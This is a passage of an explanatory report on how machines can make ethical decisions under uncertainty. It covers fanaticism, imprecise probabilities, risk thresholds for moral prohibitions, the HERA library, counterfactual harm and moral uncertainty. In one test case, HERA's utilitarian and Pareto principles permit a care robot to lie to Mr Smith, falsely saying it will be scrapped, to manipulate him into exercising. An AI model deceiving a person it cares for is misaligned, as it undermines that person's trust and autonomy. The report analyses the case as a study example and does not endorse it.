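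Wilkinson's positive case for fanaticism rests on the problems with the alternatives. One of his premises is that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. If saving one person for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving a million for certain should be better than a 90% chance of saving two million. Capped utility violates this premise. Wilkinson argues that anyone who keeps it but rejects fanaticism must give enormous importance to arbitrarily small differences in probability, much as a rule with a threshold does. He also makes the objection about distant galaxies using the example of ancient Egypt, arguing that a theory that rejects fanaticism can make today's decisions depend on how well the Egyptians lived.

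These arguments show that avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but fanaticism still has drawbacks of its own. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people can use decision theory where it works and abandon it, without being irrational, when it leads to paradox. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects and fails at extreme speeds. Tarsney, in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), defends the middle position that a range of attitudes to extreme risks is rational, and that only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

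A person can decide case by case when to stop trusting the calculation, but a machine's designer has to specify this in advance, which brings back the problem of thresholds. However the philosophical question is settled, the designer has a good reason for caution: nobody can test whether a machine is well calibrated at probabilities of one in a trillion, because that would take trillions of comparable cases. When a decision depends on such a probability, the machine could therefore refer it to a person instead of acting.

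### When the evidence supports only a range

So far the machine has had one probability for each outcome, however small, but sometimes the evidence is too thin to provide one. Suppose the available medical records are compatible with any prior for a stroke between 0.1% and 2.4%. Once the resident shows signs of a stroke, the range becomes 1% to about 20%. This includes the 2.4% threshold for calling, so the care robot should wait if the probability is at the low end and call if it is at the high end.

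An *imprecise probability* represents a belief by a set of probability distributions instead of one. The robot applies Bayes's rule to each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to expected utility theory: imprecise probabilities, unbounded value, goods that people cannot compare, and risk aversion.

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet whose odds they know. No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less probable than red and the second implies that it is more probable.

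The robot can wait, phone the resident's daughter or call an ambulance. If it uses a range of probabilities, each of these acts has a range of expected utilities.

| Act | If the probability is 1% | If the probability is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1.0 | −20.0 |
| Telephone the daughter | −1.4 | −8.8 |
| Call an ambulance | −2.2 | −5.6 |

The main rules for choosing give different advice:

| Rule | Advice |
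|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin: pick the act with the highest expected utility in its worst case | Call an ambulance |
| Gamma-maximax: pick the act with the highest expected utility in its best case | Wait |
| Hurwicz's rule: average the best and worst cases, here with equal weights | Call an ambulance |
| Minimax regret: make the greatest shortfall from the best act as small as possible | Call an ambulance |
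| E-admissibility: permit any act that is best at some probability in the range | All three |
| Maximality: permit any act unless one alternative beats it at every probability in the range | All three |

Gamma-maximin's caution may suit emergencies, but it can make the robot a nuisance. Before any signs appear, when the probability range is 0.1% to 2.4%, the worst case is −2.4 for waiting and −1.9 for telephoning, so the robot would telephone the daughter every morning. The rule also makes mugging easier, because the robot must act on the highest probability it cannot exclude. Minimax regret takes more account of the downsides of caution. In the stroke case it favours the ambulance, because calling one falls short of the best act by at most 1.2, while waiting can fall short by 14.4.

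E-admissibility and maximality differ when an act is a compromise that is never the best option. Suppose the daughter is away and the robot can instead message a neighbour, with a utility of −43.5 if there is a stroke and −1.5 if there is not. Maximality permits this because messaging the neighbour is better than calling an ambulance at 1% and better than waiting at 20%. E-admissibility rules it out because, at every probability, either waiting or calling an ambulance is better than messaging the neighbour. Both rules often permit several acts, so the designer has to add a way of choosing among them.

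### Objections to using a range

Critics say that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. A designer who cannot justify a prior of 1% may not be able to justify 0.1% and 2.4% either. Ranges can also lead to foolish combinations of choices. In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on the same statement. The first loses $10 if the statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both wins $5 whatever happens. But if an agent's probability for the statement ranges from 20% to 80%, each bet has a worst-case expected value of −$5. An agent that followed gamma-maximin and considered each bet separately would refuse both. Defenders reply that the agent should take into account the bets it has already been offered, which requires it to plan over a series of decisions.

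Evidence can also make a belief less precise, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a nurse knows whether the resident took her tablets, and the robot's probability that the resident did ranges from 10% to 90%. The nurse tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports only whether it "matches" the answer, where heads matches yes and tails matches no. Before the report, the robot gives heads a probability of 50%. After either report, that probability ranges from 10% to 90%. An agent using gamma-maximin might give something up to avoid hearing the report, as Buchak's cautious agent would to avoid some news.

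A Bayesian who uses single probabilities can still test a decision against a range. If the robot should call an ambulance at every probability in the range, the designer doesn't need to choose among them. If it should call at some probabilities but not others, more evidence may settle the decision. For example, another sign that is ten times as probable with a stroke as without one would move the range from 1%–20% to about 9%–71%, which is entirely above the threshold. When there is no time to collect more evidence, someone has to pick a number or a rule, and the large difference between the possible losses is a good reason to call.

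### Effects nobody can foresee

The evidence is thinnest for remote consequences. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in southern Germany in 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts can have effects like this, because even a small delay can change which child a couple conceives, and that child's descendants will affect many others. Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, so if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

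Maximising expected utility appears to avoid this problem. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but killing her might too, and nobody in the bandit's position had reason to think either was more likely to. The remote possibilities cancel, so the choice depends on the foreseeable good of saving her life. In 2016 Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases of what she called simple cluelessness, where the evidence is symmetrical. The reply requires some version of the Principle of Indifference, though a more modest one than the version that fails for squares of unknown size.

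Greaves thought other cases are harder. Distributing bednets saves children from malaria, but it may also affect population growth, the economy and politics for generations. There are specific reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others bad, but no clear way to weigh them. She called this complex cluelessness. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 80 and a remote effect of either plus or minus a million. If the two are equally probable, the expected benefit is 80. If the probability of the good effect is somewhere between 49% and 51%, the expected benefit is between −19,920 and 20,080, so the foreseeable 80 hardly matters.

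*Maximal Cluelessness* (Andreas Mogensen, 2021) argues that if we combine ranges of probabilities with the maximality rule, we may be unable to say that giving to an effective charity is better than giving to an ineffective one. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that the problem is worse than using ranges accounts for, because there are many possible consequences we have not thought of.

Someone who accepts only precise probabilities can reply that we should make a best guess and act on it. This always gives an answer, but in the example, changing the guess by a hundredth of a percentage point changes the expected benefit by 200, which is more than the foreseeable benefit. Another reply is that most effects fade, so a bednet makes little difference to the world a thousand years from now. That may be true of effects on economies and institutions. It is less plausible for effects on who gets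 born, although those are also the most likely to be symmetrical.

A newer reply is to set aside the effects about which we are clueless. Sylvester Kollin and co-authors formalized this in 2025 as "bracketing". The bednet donor would then decide based on the children's lives. But the rule can go wrong if effects are set aside one at a time. Suppose an act benefits a resident by 80 and affects two groups of strangers. The effect on one group could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, and the effect on the other always brings the two groups' total to −200. A donor who considered each group separately would set both effects aside as too uncertain and choose the act, even though it causes a net loss of 120.

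A care robot mostly avoids the problem because its designer has given it utilities only for the resident and a few people nearby. A machine that advised a government on malaria or population policy would have to include effects on later generations, because the government wants to know about those too.

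## Duties, rights and the probability of harm

A machine that maximises expected utility will do almost anything if the benefit is large enough. The care robot would then lie to its resident, and a surgical robot would kill one patient to transplant his organs into five others. Many people think some acts of this kind are wrong however much good they do. An absolute prohibition is one that no benefit can outweigh. Immanuel Kant defended an absolute prohibition on breaking promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe, a twentieth-century British philosopher, defended one on knowingly punishing an innocent person.

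Such a rule is easy to apply when everyone knows who is innocent. A machine can usually only estimate the probability that an act would break the rule, so its designer has to decide how high that probability must be before the rule applies.

### Why banning every risk bans nearly everything

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects to applying the rule whenever the probability is above zero, because almost any act has some chance of being almost any kind of act. Someone who cooks dinner may be breaking a promise they made years ago and forgot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian. A care robot under an absolute ban on causing death would be useless. It could not make tea, because the resident might choke on it,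 although it might be permitted to stand still.

If the rule applies only when the probability of harm is 100%, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. It would then allow a robot to shoot at an innocent person for a large enough benefit, even if the robot had only a one-in-a-million chance of missing.

That leaves a limit in between, such as 5%. Critics ask why it should be 5% and not 4% or 6%. Safety engineers set such limits routinely. *Stop at red?* (Lopez-Miguel, 2023) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international safety standard, in which the limit depends on the severity of the harm. An accident with a frequency between one in 100,000 and one in a million is "tolerable" if it would kill one person and "undesirable" if it would kill several. These figures are also conventions, but engineers can agree on them openly and revise them. A limit has a more serious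 problem when risks add up.

### How permitted risks become a forbidden one

Suppose the limit is 5%, and two independent acts each have a 4% chance of killing an innocent person. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the rule permits either act alone but forbids doing both.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, made this problem well known with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a danger by accident. If each skier independently has a probability p of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 2p − p². When p is just below the highest probability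 of innocence at which the theory permits shooting, the marksman may shoot each skier considered separately but may not shoot both.

A defender of the limit could reply that the marksman should consider each shot separately. But if he had only one bullet and could hit both skiers with it, shooting them would be a single act with a risk of 7.84%, which the rule forbids. The reply therefore implies that killing both skiers is permissible with two bullets but wrong with one, which is hard to believe.

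Huemer applies the same argument to criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, which is 0.005% if the limit is 5% and far stricter than any real court's standard. At that risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would still pass 5% after just over 1,000 convictions, and a million convictions would include about 50 innocent people. If the ban covers the whole policy, no large country can have criminal courts.

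### Repairing the limit

One repair is to apply the limit to the total risk an agent creates. A jury that has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent would then have only about 1% left. As Huemer points out, it would have to be 99% sure to convict in its next trial, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure. A care robot with a lifetime risk allowance would have to stop giving out medicine once it had used up the allowance, even if the resident badly needed the next tablet.

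Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed in 2008 to apply the limit to each potential victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed. The original problem returns if both risks fall on the same person. Huemer also shows that the proposal can favour terrible acts. A soldier can end a war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

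- He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent and are otherwise all enemy fighters.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

With a limit of 10% per person, the rule forbids only the shooting. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%, so the rule permits killing a million of them.

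Other absolutists rely on intentions. The doctrine of double effect forbids intending harm as a goal or as a means, but can permit harm that is only a foreseen side effect of doing something good. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory may know for certain that he does not intend to kill civilians, even if he does not know whether any will die. Smith and Jackson doubt that people can be so sure of their own intentions. An engineer may be able to read a robot's goals from its program, so this objection is weaker for some machines. However, the doctrine does not help the marksman decide what to do, because he intends to shoot the skiers but doesn't know whether they are innocent.

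Huemer's own solution replaces absolute prohibitions with rules that each have a large but finite weight. If killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 1,000 people die, a 4% chance of killing one is as bad as letting 40 die. Two such acts are as bad as letting 80 die, so the risks add up without paradox. The drawback is that a large enough benefit would justify killing an innocent person even when the death is certain.

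Capping the value of the benefits can preserve the ban on acts that are certain to kill an innocent person. Suppose saving lives can never be worth more than 100, however many lives are saved, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. No benefit can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough one can justify a risk of up to 10%. According to the encyclopedia, this approach inherits the general problems of capped utility. It also makes the verdict on one act depend on other acts. Suppose two acts each carry an 8% risk of killing an innocent person, an expected loss of 80, and each alone would bring a benefit of 90. Either act alone is worthwhile, but together they have an expected loss of 160 and a benefit of at most 100.

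A designer could instead rank the prohibition above every benefit and have the machine minimise the probability of breaking it. Avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone would then matter more than saving a city. Ignoring very small probabilities would prevent that result, but Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that doing so has a "hefty cost" for rational choice, as the examples of fires in 10,000 homes suggested.

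Some philosophers object to every version that uses expected utility. Suppose a driver races through a village and by luck hits nobody. Many people think that he still wronged the villagers, and that his drive was therefore morally worse than a safe one with the same result. Standard expected utility theory gives an outcome the same utility whatever its probability. A designer can record the risk as part of the outcome, but the utilities then depend on the probabilities, which the standard theory does not allow. Some critics, including Tenenbaum in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, would rather build a theory of duties under risk that does not start by ranking states of the world.

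### Risks to people nobody can name

Suppose a hospital can use its last supply of a drug to cure Farah, who will otherwise die, or to protect 1,000 other people, who each have a 0.5% chance of dying without it. Protecting the 1,000 would save five lives on average, so a machine that maximised the expected number of lives saved would let Farah die.

Contractualists think an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add many small complaints together to outweigh a large one. For *ex ante* contractualists, a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Farah faces certain death and everyone else faces a 0.5% risk of death, so on this view the hospital should cure Farah. For *ex post* contractualists, the complaint depends on what actually happens to the person. If the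 hospital cures Farah, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the others will die, and that person's complaint will be as serious as hers would have been. *Ex post* contractualists who choose between equally serious complaints by counting them would protect the 1,000.

The ex ante view has the advantage of permitting ordinary life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, reasonable people accept tiny risks of death for small benefits, for example when they cycle to a shop instead of walking. They could therefore accept a principle that lets everyone drive on residential streets. The ex post view seems to forbid this, because someone will eventually be killed and can complain that others gained only convenience. Discounting this complaint by the probability that someone will have it hardly helps, because if a million pedestrians each face a one-in-a-million risk, the chance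 that at least one dies is still about 63%.

But the ex ante view is too sensitive to information. Suppose a blood test could reveal which five of the 1,000 people will die without the drug. Those five would then have complaints as strong as Farah's, and the hospital would have a reason to save them instead. The test would reverse the decision without changing anyone's medical condition. A company that followed this view could make its machines' choices easier to justify by not finding out who was in danger, as happens when the soldier's computer picks a city at random.

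Hansson, the philosopher whose objection to expected utility came up in connection with self-driving cars, suggests that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. To pass this test, a city might have to build safer crossings or slow traffic for the sake of people who never travel by car.

People also differ in how much risk they will take. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a government can either reduce air pollution, which would lengthen everyone's life by about six months, or prevent fatal road accidents, which would lengthen lives by three months on average. A cautious person might prefer to prevent accidents, because each one is a catastrophe for its victim. Buchak argued in 2017 that if we know people's attitudes to risk, we should use those attitudes to evaluate the effects on them.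 Luc Bovens argued in 2015 that someone who decides for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be.

### Looking back from each possible outcome

Hansson also developed a procedure for deciding under risk, called *hypothetical retrospection*. The decision-maker imagines each way an act could turn out and asks whether, looking back from that outcome, the choice would be defensible given what was known at the time.

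In his example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. A person who tosses the coin and loses can say that a 50% chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple, while a person who takes the apple has to admit giving up a good chance of something far better. Tossing the coin is the better choice because it is defensible after either result. This procedure doesn't require anyone to say how many apples a holiday is worth.

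In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned this into a program. For each act, a designer lists the possible *branches*, which are sequences of events with probabilities. A designer without exact figures can enter a word such as "probable", which stands for about 63% to 87%. The designer also supplies two kinds of values. *Utility classes* are ranked groups of utilities, and anything in a higher class outweighs any amount in a lower one. *Forbidden states* are facts that a moral rule prohibits, such as somebody breaking the law.

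Each branch then gives rise to an argument that the act leading to it was acceptable. An argument for one act *attacks* an argument for another if, by some moral standard, the attacked branch turned out worse and the act behind it also had worse prospects. An unlucky result alone is therefore not enough. An act's acceptability is the total probability of its unattacked branches, and the program picks the act with the highest acceptability.

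The test case is a university's automated library. A student starts revising the night before an exam, and the system's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. The system can use these records without the other students' permission to recommend the book, or it can ignore the records. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so recommending it raises the overall chance of passing from 30% to 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out.

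| Values given to the program | Recommending the book | Ignoring the records | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Others finding out also costs 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Others finding out costs 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out is in a higher utility class | 5% risk | No risk | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule | Ignore |

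The first three rows give expected utilities, and in each case the program picks the act with the higher one. This happens whenever there is only one class of utilities and no forbidden state, because every attack on the act with the highest expected utility can be answered, while each rival has at least one branch open to an unanswerable attack. The program then makes the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but also gives an explanation that people can follow.

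Its choices can differ in the last two rows, where some familiar problems return. With a higher utility class, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the others find out would have decided the matter. Kolker and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn that a higher class takes priority however remote its probability. In the last row, recommending has an acceptability of 0 because every branch breaks the rule. Ignoring the records has an acceptability of 0.3 because the student fails in 70% of cases and could have had a better chance. The result would be the same if passing were worth a million, because acceptability depends on how often a choice is open to attack, not on how much is lost.

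### Whether to steal insulin

The machine in the library makes only one choice. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to plans with many steps. It uses a Markov decision process, like the one designed for the Utilibot, but replaces the single reward with a separate measure for each moral theory. A designer can rank the theories or treat them as equals.

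The algorithm has two stages. It first searches forward from the starting situation and discards any plan that is worse than another by one measure and no better by the rest. It then lists every way each remaining plan could turn out and compares the plans by hypothetical retrospection. The best plan has the lowest *non-acceptability*, which is the probability of being open to attack, summed over the theories. The planner can also have an ordinary goal and a limit on costs, which would keep a company's machine, for example, from bankrupting the company by donating to charity.

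The test is a well-known dilemma in which Hal has lost his insulin and will probably die before his next delivery in 200 minutes. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to take it, and she may die without it. In each ten-minute step, Hal has a 60% chance of dying without insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance if he takes hers. There is also a 20% chance that someone catches Hal on the way.

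| Theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Both, with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, with a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 |

Judging by the inputs, the score of 0.109 appears to reflect the risk that Carla dies after Hal takes the insulin. Kolker and colleagues instead suggest that it is above zero because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. Hal's chance of surviving two steps and avoiding capture is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 12.8%. If he then takes the insulin, Carla has an 85% chance of dying over the remaining 18 steps. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10.9%, which matches the score. The other scores also fit this explanation. The ban on stealing adds 0.128,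 the chance that Hal lives long enough to steal. Leaving a large sum covers the cost 70% of the time, so the weaker ban adds only 0.038.

The plan therefore raises Hal's chance of living by about 13 percentage points and lowers Carla's by about 11, but the method does not treat this as a nearly even exchange. Hal is almost certain to die if he waits, and whenever he does, waiting can be criticized because he could have tried to steal the insulin. Waiting therefore scores close to 1, even though stealing would have prevented only about one in eight of those deaths. The planner would choose to steal even if taking the insulin were certain to kill Carla. The score also depends on how a designer divides the theories, since listing the same ban twice would double its weight.

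The planner solved each version in under a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Checking an act against several principles

HERA, the software library that appeared in the survey of ethical machines, judges an act by several principles separately and does not combine the results. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe three of them. The utilitarian principle permits only the acts with the highest total utility. The Pareto principle forbids an act if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. The principle of double effect permits an act only if it meets five conditions:

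- The act is not bad in itself.
- The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
- The agent intends some good consequence.
- No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
- The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

HERA applies these principles to a causal model of the situation. Lindner and colleagues tried it on three dilemmas. In the first, a bystander can divert a trolley from five people towards one. In the second, a boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest one into the sea. In the third, a care robot can get Mr Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will be scrapped if he doesn't.

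| Act | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Let it run | Forbidden | Permitted | Not applicable |
| Throw the man overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Keep him on the boat | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Lie to Mr Smith | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Tell him the truth | Forbidden | Permitted | Not applicable |

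The principle of double effect forbids the lie because Mr Smith's false belief is the means of making him healthy. More surprisingly, it permits throwing the man overboard, because in HERA an act counts as the cause of a death only if the person would have lived without it, and this man would have drowned anyway.

These predictions don't use probability, and HERA's model treats the lie as certain to work. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5. If HERA could represent a lie that might fail, its utilitarian principle would permit lying only when the chance of success was above 10%, because success would raise utility by 10 and the false belief would lower it by 1. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes to future work.

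HERA uses probability when the robot is unsure what people value. In a deliberately absurd example, the robot does not know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is good or bad. It starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something good as something bad, and four times as likely to condemn something bad as something good. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, the robot uses Bayes's rule to raise the probability that baking is good and killing is bad to 64%. The probability that the utilitarian principle permits baking is then 80%, and the probability that it permits killing is 20%.

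HERA outputs these numbers but has no rule for acting on them. A designer who wanted the robot to act only when it was sure an act was permissible would need to choose a threshold. The marksman's problem would then return, because two acts that are each 96% likely to be permissible may be only 92% likely to both be permissible.

### Patients who would have lived

HERA's verdict on the boat depends on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson also used counterfactuals to measure harm in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). In their approach, an act harms a person to the extent that it leaves them worse off than some default act, such as doing nothing, would have.

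Two treatments can save the same number of people but harm different numbers. Suppose half of the patients with a disease survive without treatment. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. A strong drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that is unrelated to whether they would have survived the disease untreated.

| | Mild drug | Strong drug |
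|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

If the utilities depend only on whether a patient lives, the two drugs have the same expected utility. But one in ten patients who take the strong drug die when they would have survived without treatment. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save has a reason to prefer the mild drug.

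Richens and his co-authors proved that this is a general problem. If a machine maximises an objective that depends only on what actually happens, some possible changes in its environment would lead it to cause needless harm, meaning that it could have achieved as much with less harm. The theorem depends on the counterfactual definition of harm, so someone who defines harm as a bad outcome, whatever the alternative would have been, can reject its conclusion.

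A designer can accept the theorem and still take averages, by subtracting a penalty for counterfactual harm from the utility of each outcome and maximising the expected total. Suppose survival is worth 1 and the penalty for killing someone who would have lived is w. The mild drug is then worth 0.8 and the strong one 0.8 − 0.1w, so any positive penalty makes the mild drug the better choice. If a better version of the strong drug cured 85% and killed 15%, it would be worth 0.85 − 0.075w, and the machine should choose it over the mild drug only if w were below about 0.67. Like Huemer's finite weight, the penalty makes harming people count for more without forbidding it absolutely.

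Calculating the penalty requires more information than a clinical trial can provide. In a trial, 50% of patients would survive without treatment and 80% would survive with either drug. These results are consistent with either drug killing no patients who would otherwise have lived, or with it killing such patients in up to 20% of all cases. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the 10% comes from assuming that the allergic reaction is unrelated to the disease. If the reaction killed only patients who were going to die anyway, the strong drug would harm nobody in this sense.

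The choice of default also affects what counts as harm. If the care robot's default is to do nothing, it doesn't harm the resident by waiting while she has a stroke, because she is no worse off than she would have been under the default. If the default is to call an ambulance, waiting may harm her a great deal. A hospital that uses robots to provide emergency care would probably want the second default, since its patients rely on them for help.

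A simple comparison with what would have happened without the action can also miss harm. If two faulty robots each give the same patient a fatal dose, neither harms him by this test, because the other dose would have killed him anyway. A designer can detect this harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if neither robot had given the drug.

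## When the values themselves are uncertain

The size of the penalty for killing a patient who would otherwise have lived can decide which drug a machine should give. Suppose the designer is unsure how large it should be. She is 70% confident that a death is equally bad however it comes about, and 30% confident that killing such a patient deserves a penalty of 3, where a patient's survival is worth 1. The improved version of the strong drug is worth 0.85 on the first view and 0.625 on the second, while the mild drug is worth 0.8 on both. Another clinical trial wouldn't help her, because she already knows what both drugs do. She is uncertain about which values or moral theory are correct, which is called *moral uncertainty*.

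### Expected choiceworthiness

The Bayesian method extends to this case if the designer treats moral theories as hypotheses. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call the strength of a theory's support for an act its *choiceworthiness*. They recommend the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(a) = Σ C(T) × CW(a, T)

Here C(T) is the credence in theory T, and CW(a, T) is how choiceworthy act a is if T is correct. The strong drug scores 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.625, or about 0.78, so the machine should give the mild one, even though the designer thinks the strong drug is probably better. She would lose much more by being wrong about the strong drug than by being wrong about the mild one.

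One objection is that moral truths, unlike the results of coin tosses, could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to speak of their chances. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either. The thousandth decimal digit of π is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7.

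In one of their cases, a doctor called Susan has one vial of medicine for a human patient and a chimpanzee. Using numbers invented for this report, the whole vial would give the human 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and splitting it equally would give each of them 49. Susan is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters.

| | It counts for nothing (50%) | It counts as much as a human's (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
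|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Treat the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan should split the vial, although she is certain that this is not the best act on either view. She is in the same position as the doctor who gave the safe drug knowing that one of the other drugs was a complete cure.

A simpler rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. The rule ignores the stakes, and the result depends on how we divide theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If they then noticed that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gave each 30%, they would have to follow the rival.

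Johan Gustafsson once defended this rule but later found a more damaging problem with it. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), he imagines someone who finds two theories equally credible and knows that a new argument will soon raise the credence of one of them to, say, 60%. The person will then choose between a safe act worth 4 on both theories and a bold act worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory always selects the bold act. But whichever theory is correct, there is only a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. Always choosing the safe act is worth 4, so the rule leads to a plan that is worse according to both theories.

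### Putting theories on one scale

The drug calculation assumed that a patient's survival is worth 1 on both views. That is reasonable when two views differ only in how they treat killing, but finding a common unit is much harder for theories that differ throughout.

MacAskill and his co-authors illustrate the difficulty of comparing values across theories with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose the value of a life is its length in years under utilitarianism and the square root of that length under prioritarianism. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are then worth 9 under utilitarianism and 1 under prioritarianism, since the square root rises from 4 to 5. For a 64-year-old, they are worth 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if the designer assumes that the younger person's extra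 years have equal value under both theories, but about 17 if she assumes this of the older person's.

An exchange rate that looks neutral can also give one theory control of nearly every decision. Total utilitarians care about the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians care about the mean. If the designer sets the rate so that the two theories have equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant, the total view will have vastly larger stakes in a world of billions. If she equalizes them in a world with far more people than ours, the average view will have the larger stakes in our world.

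A moral theory with enormous stakes can determine the choice even at a low credence, much as a mugger's promise can dominate an ordinary expected-utility calculation. In another of their cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which gives the lie a value of 9.99, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means a value of minus infinity, he must let ten people die. A value of −1,000 would also rule out the lie, because its expected value would be 0.99 × 9.99 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −0.1.

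Doug could try to avoid this problem by giving the absolutist theory a credence of zero, but then no argument could change his mind about it. If he gives it some credence, he should probably also give some to a theory on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both of his options then have infinitely bad possible results, and he can no longer use the calculation to choose between them.

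MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble for uncertainty about facts, so whatever solves one problem will probably solve the other. They also suggest comparing the theories on a different scale, on which a lie is equally bad according to both. A life then has only infinitesimal value for the absolutist, and utilitarianism has by far the larger stakes, so Doug should lie even if he has only a little credence in this comparison. The second reply gives the right answer in Doug's case, but that answer depends on a choice of scale for which there is little evidence.

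In 2024, Jazon Szabo and co-authors proposed replacing the average with a median or an average that leaves out the extremes. The median value of Doug's lie is 9.99, so he tells it. But with a median, he would also ignore a 40% credence that an act is a moral catastrophe.

### Letting theories vote

Where no common scale exists, MacAskill and his co-authors recommend *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, then weights each theory by its credence. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), a paper from Uber's AI laboratory, tests a version of this on agents trained on trolley problems in a small grid world. Its utilitarian theory counts every harm, and its deontological theory counts only the harms that the agent causes. In one problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch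 the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The table shows the values for a group of five, with scores normalised for this choice alone.

| | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
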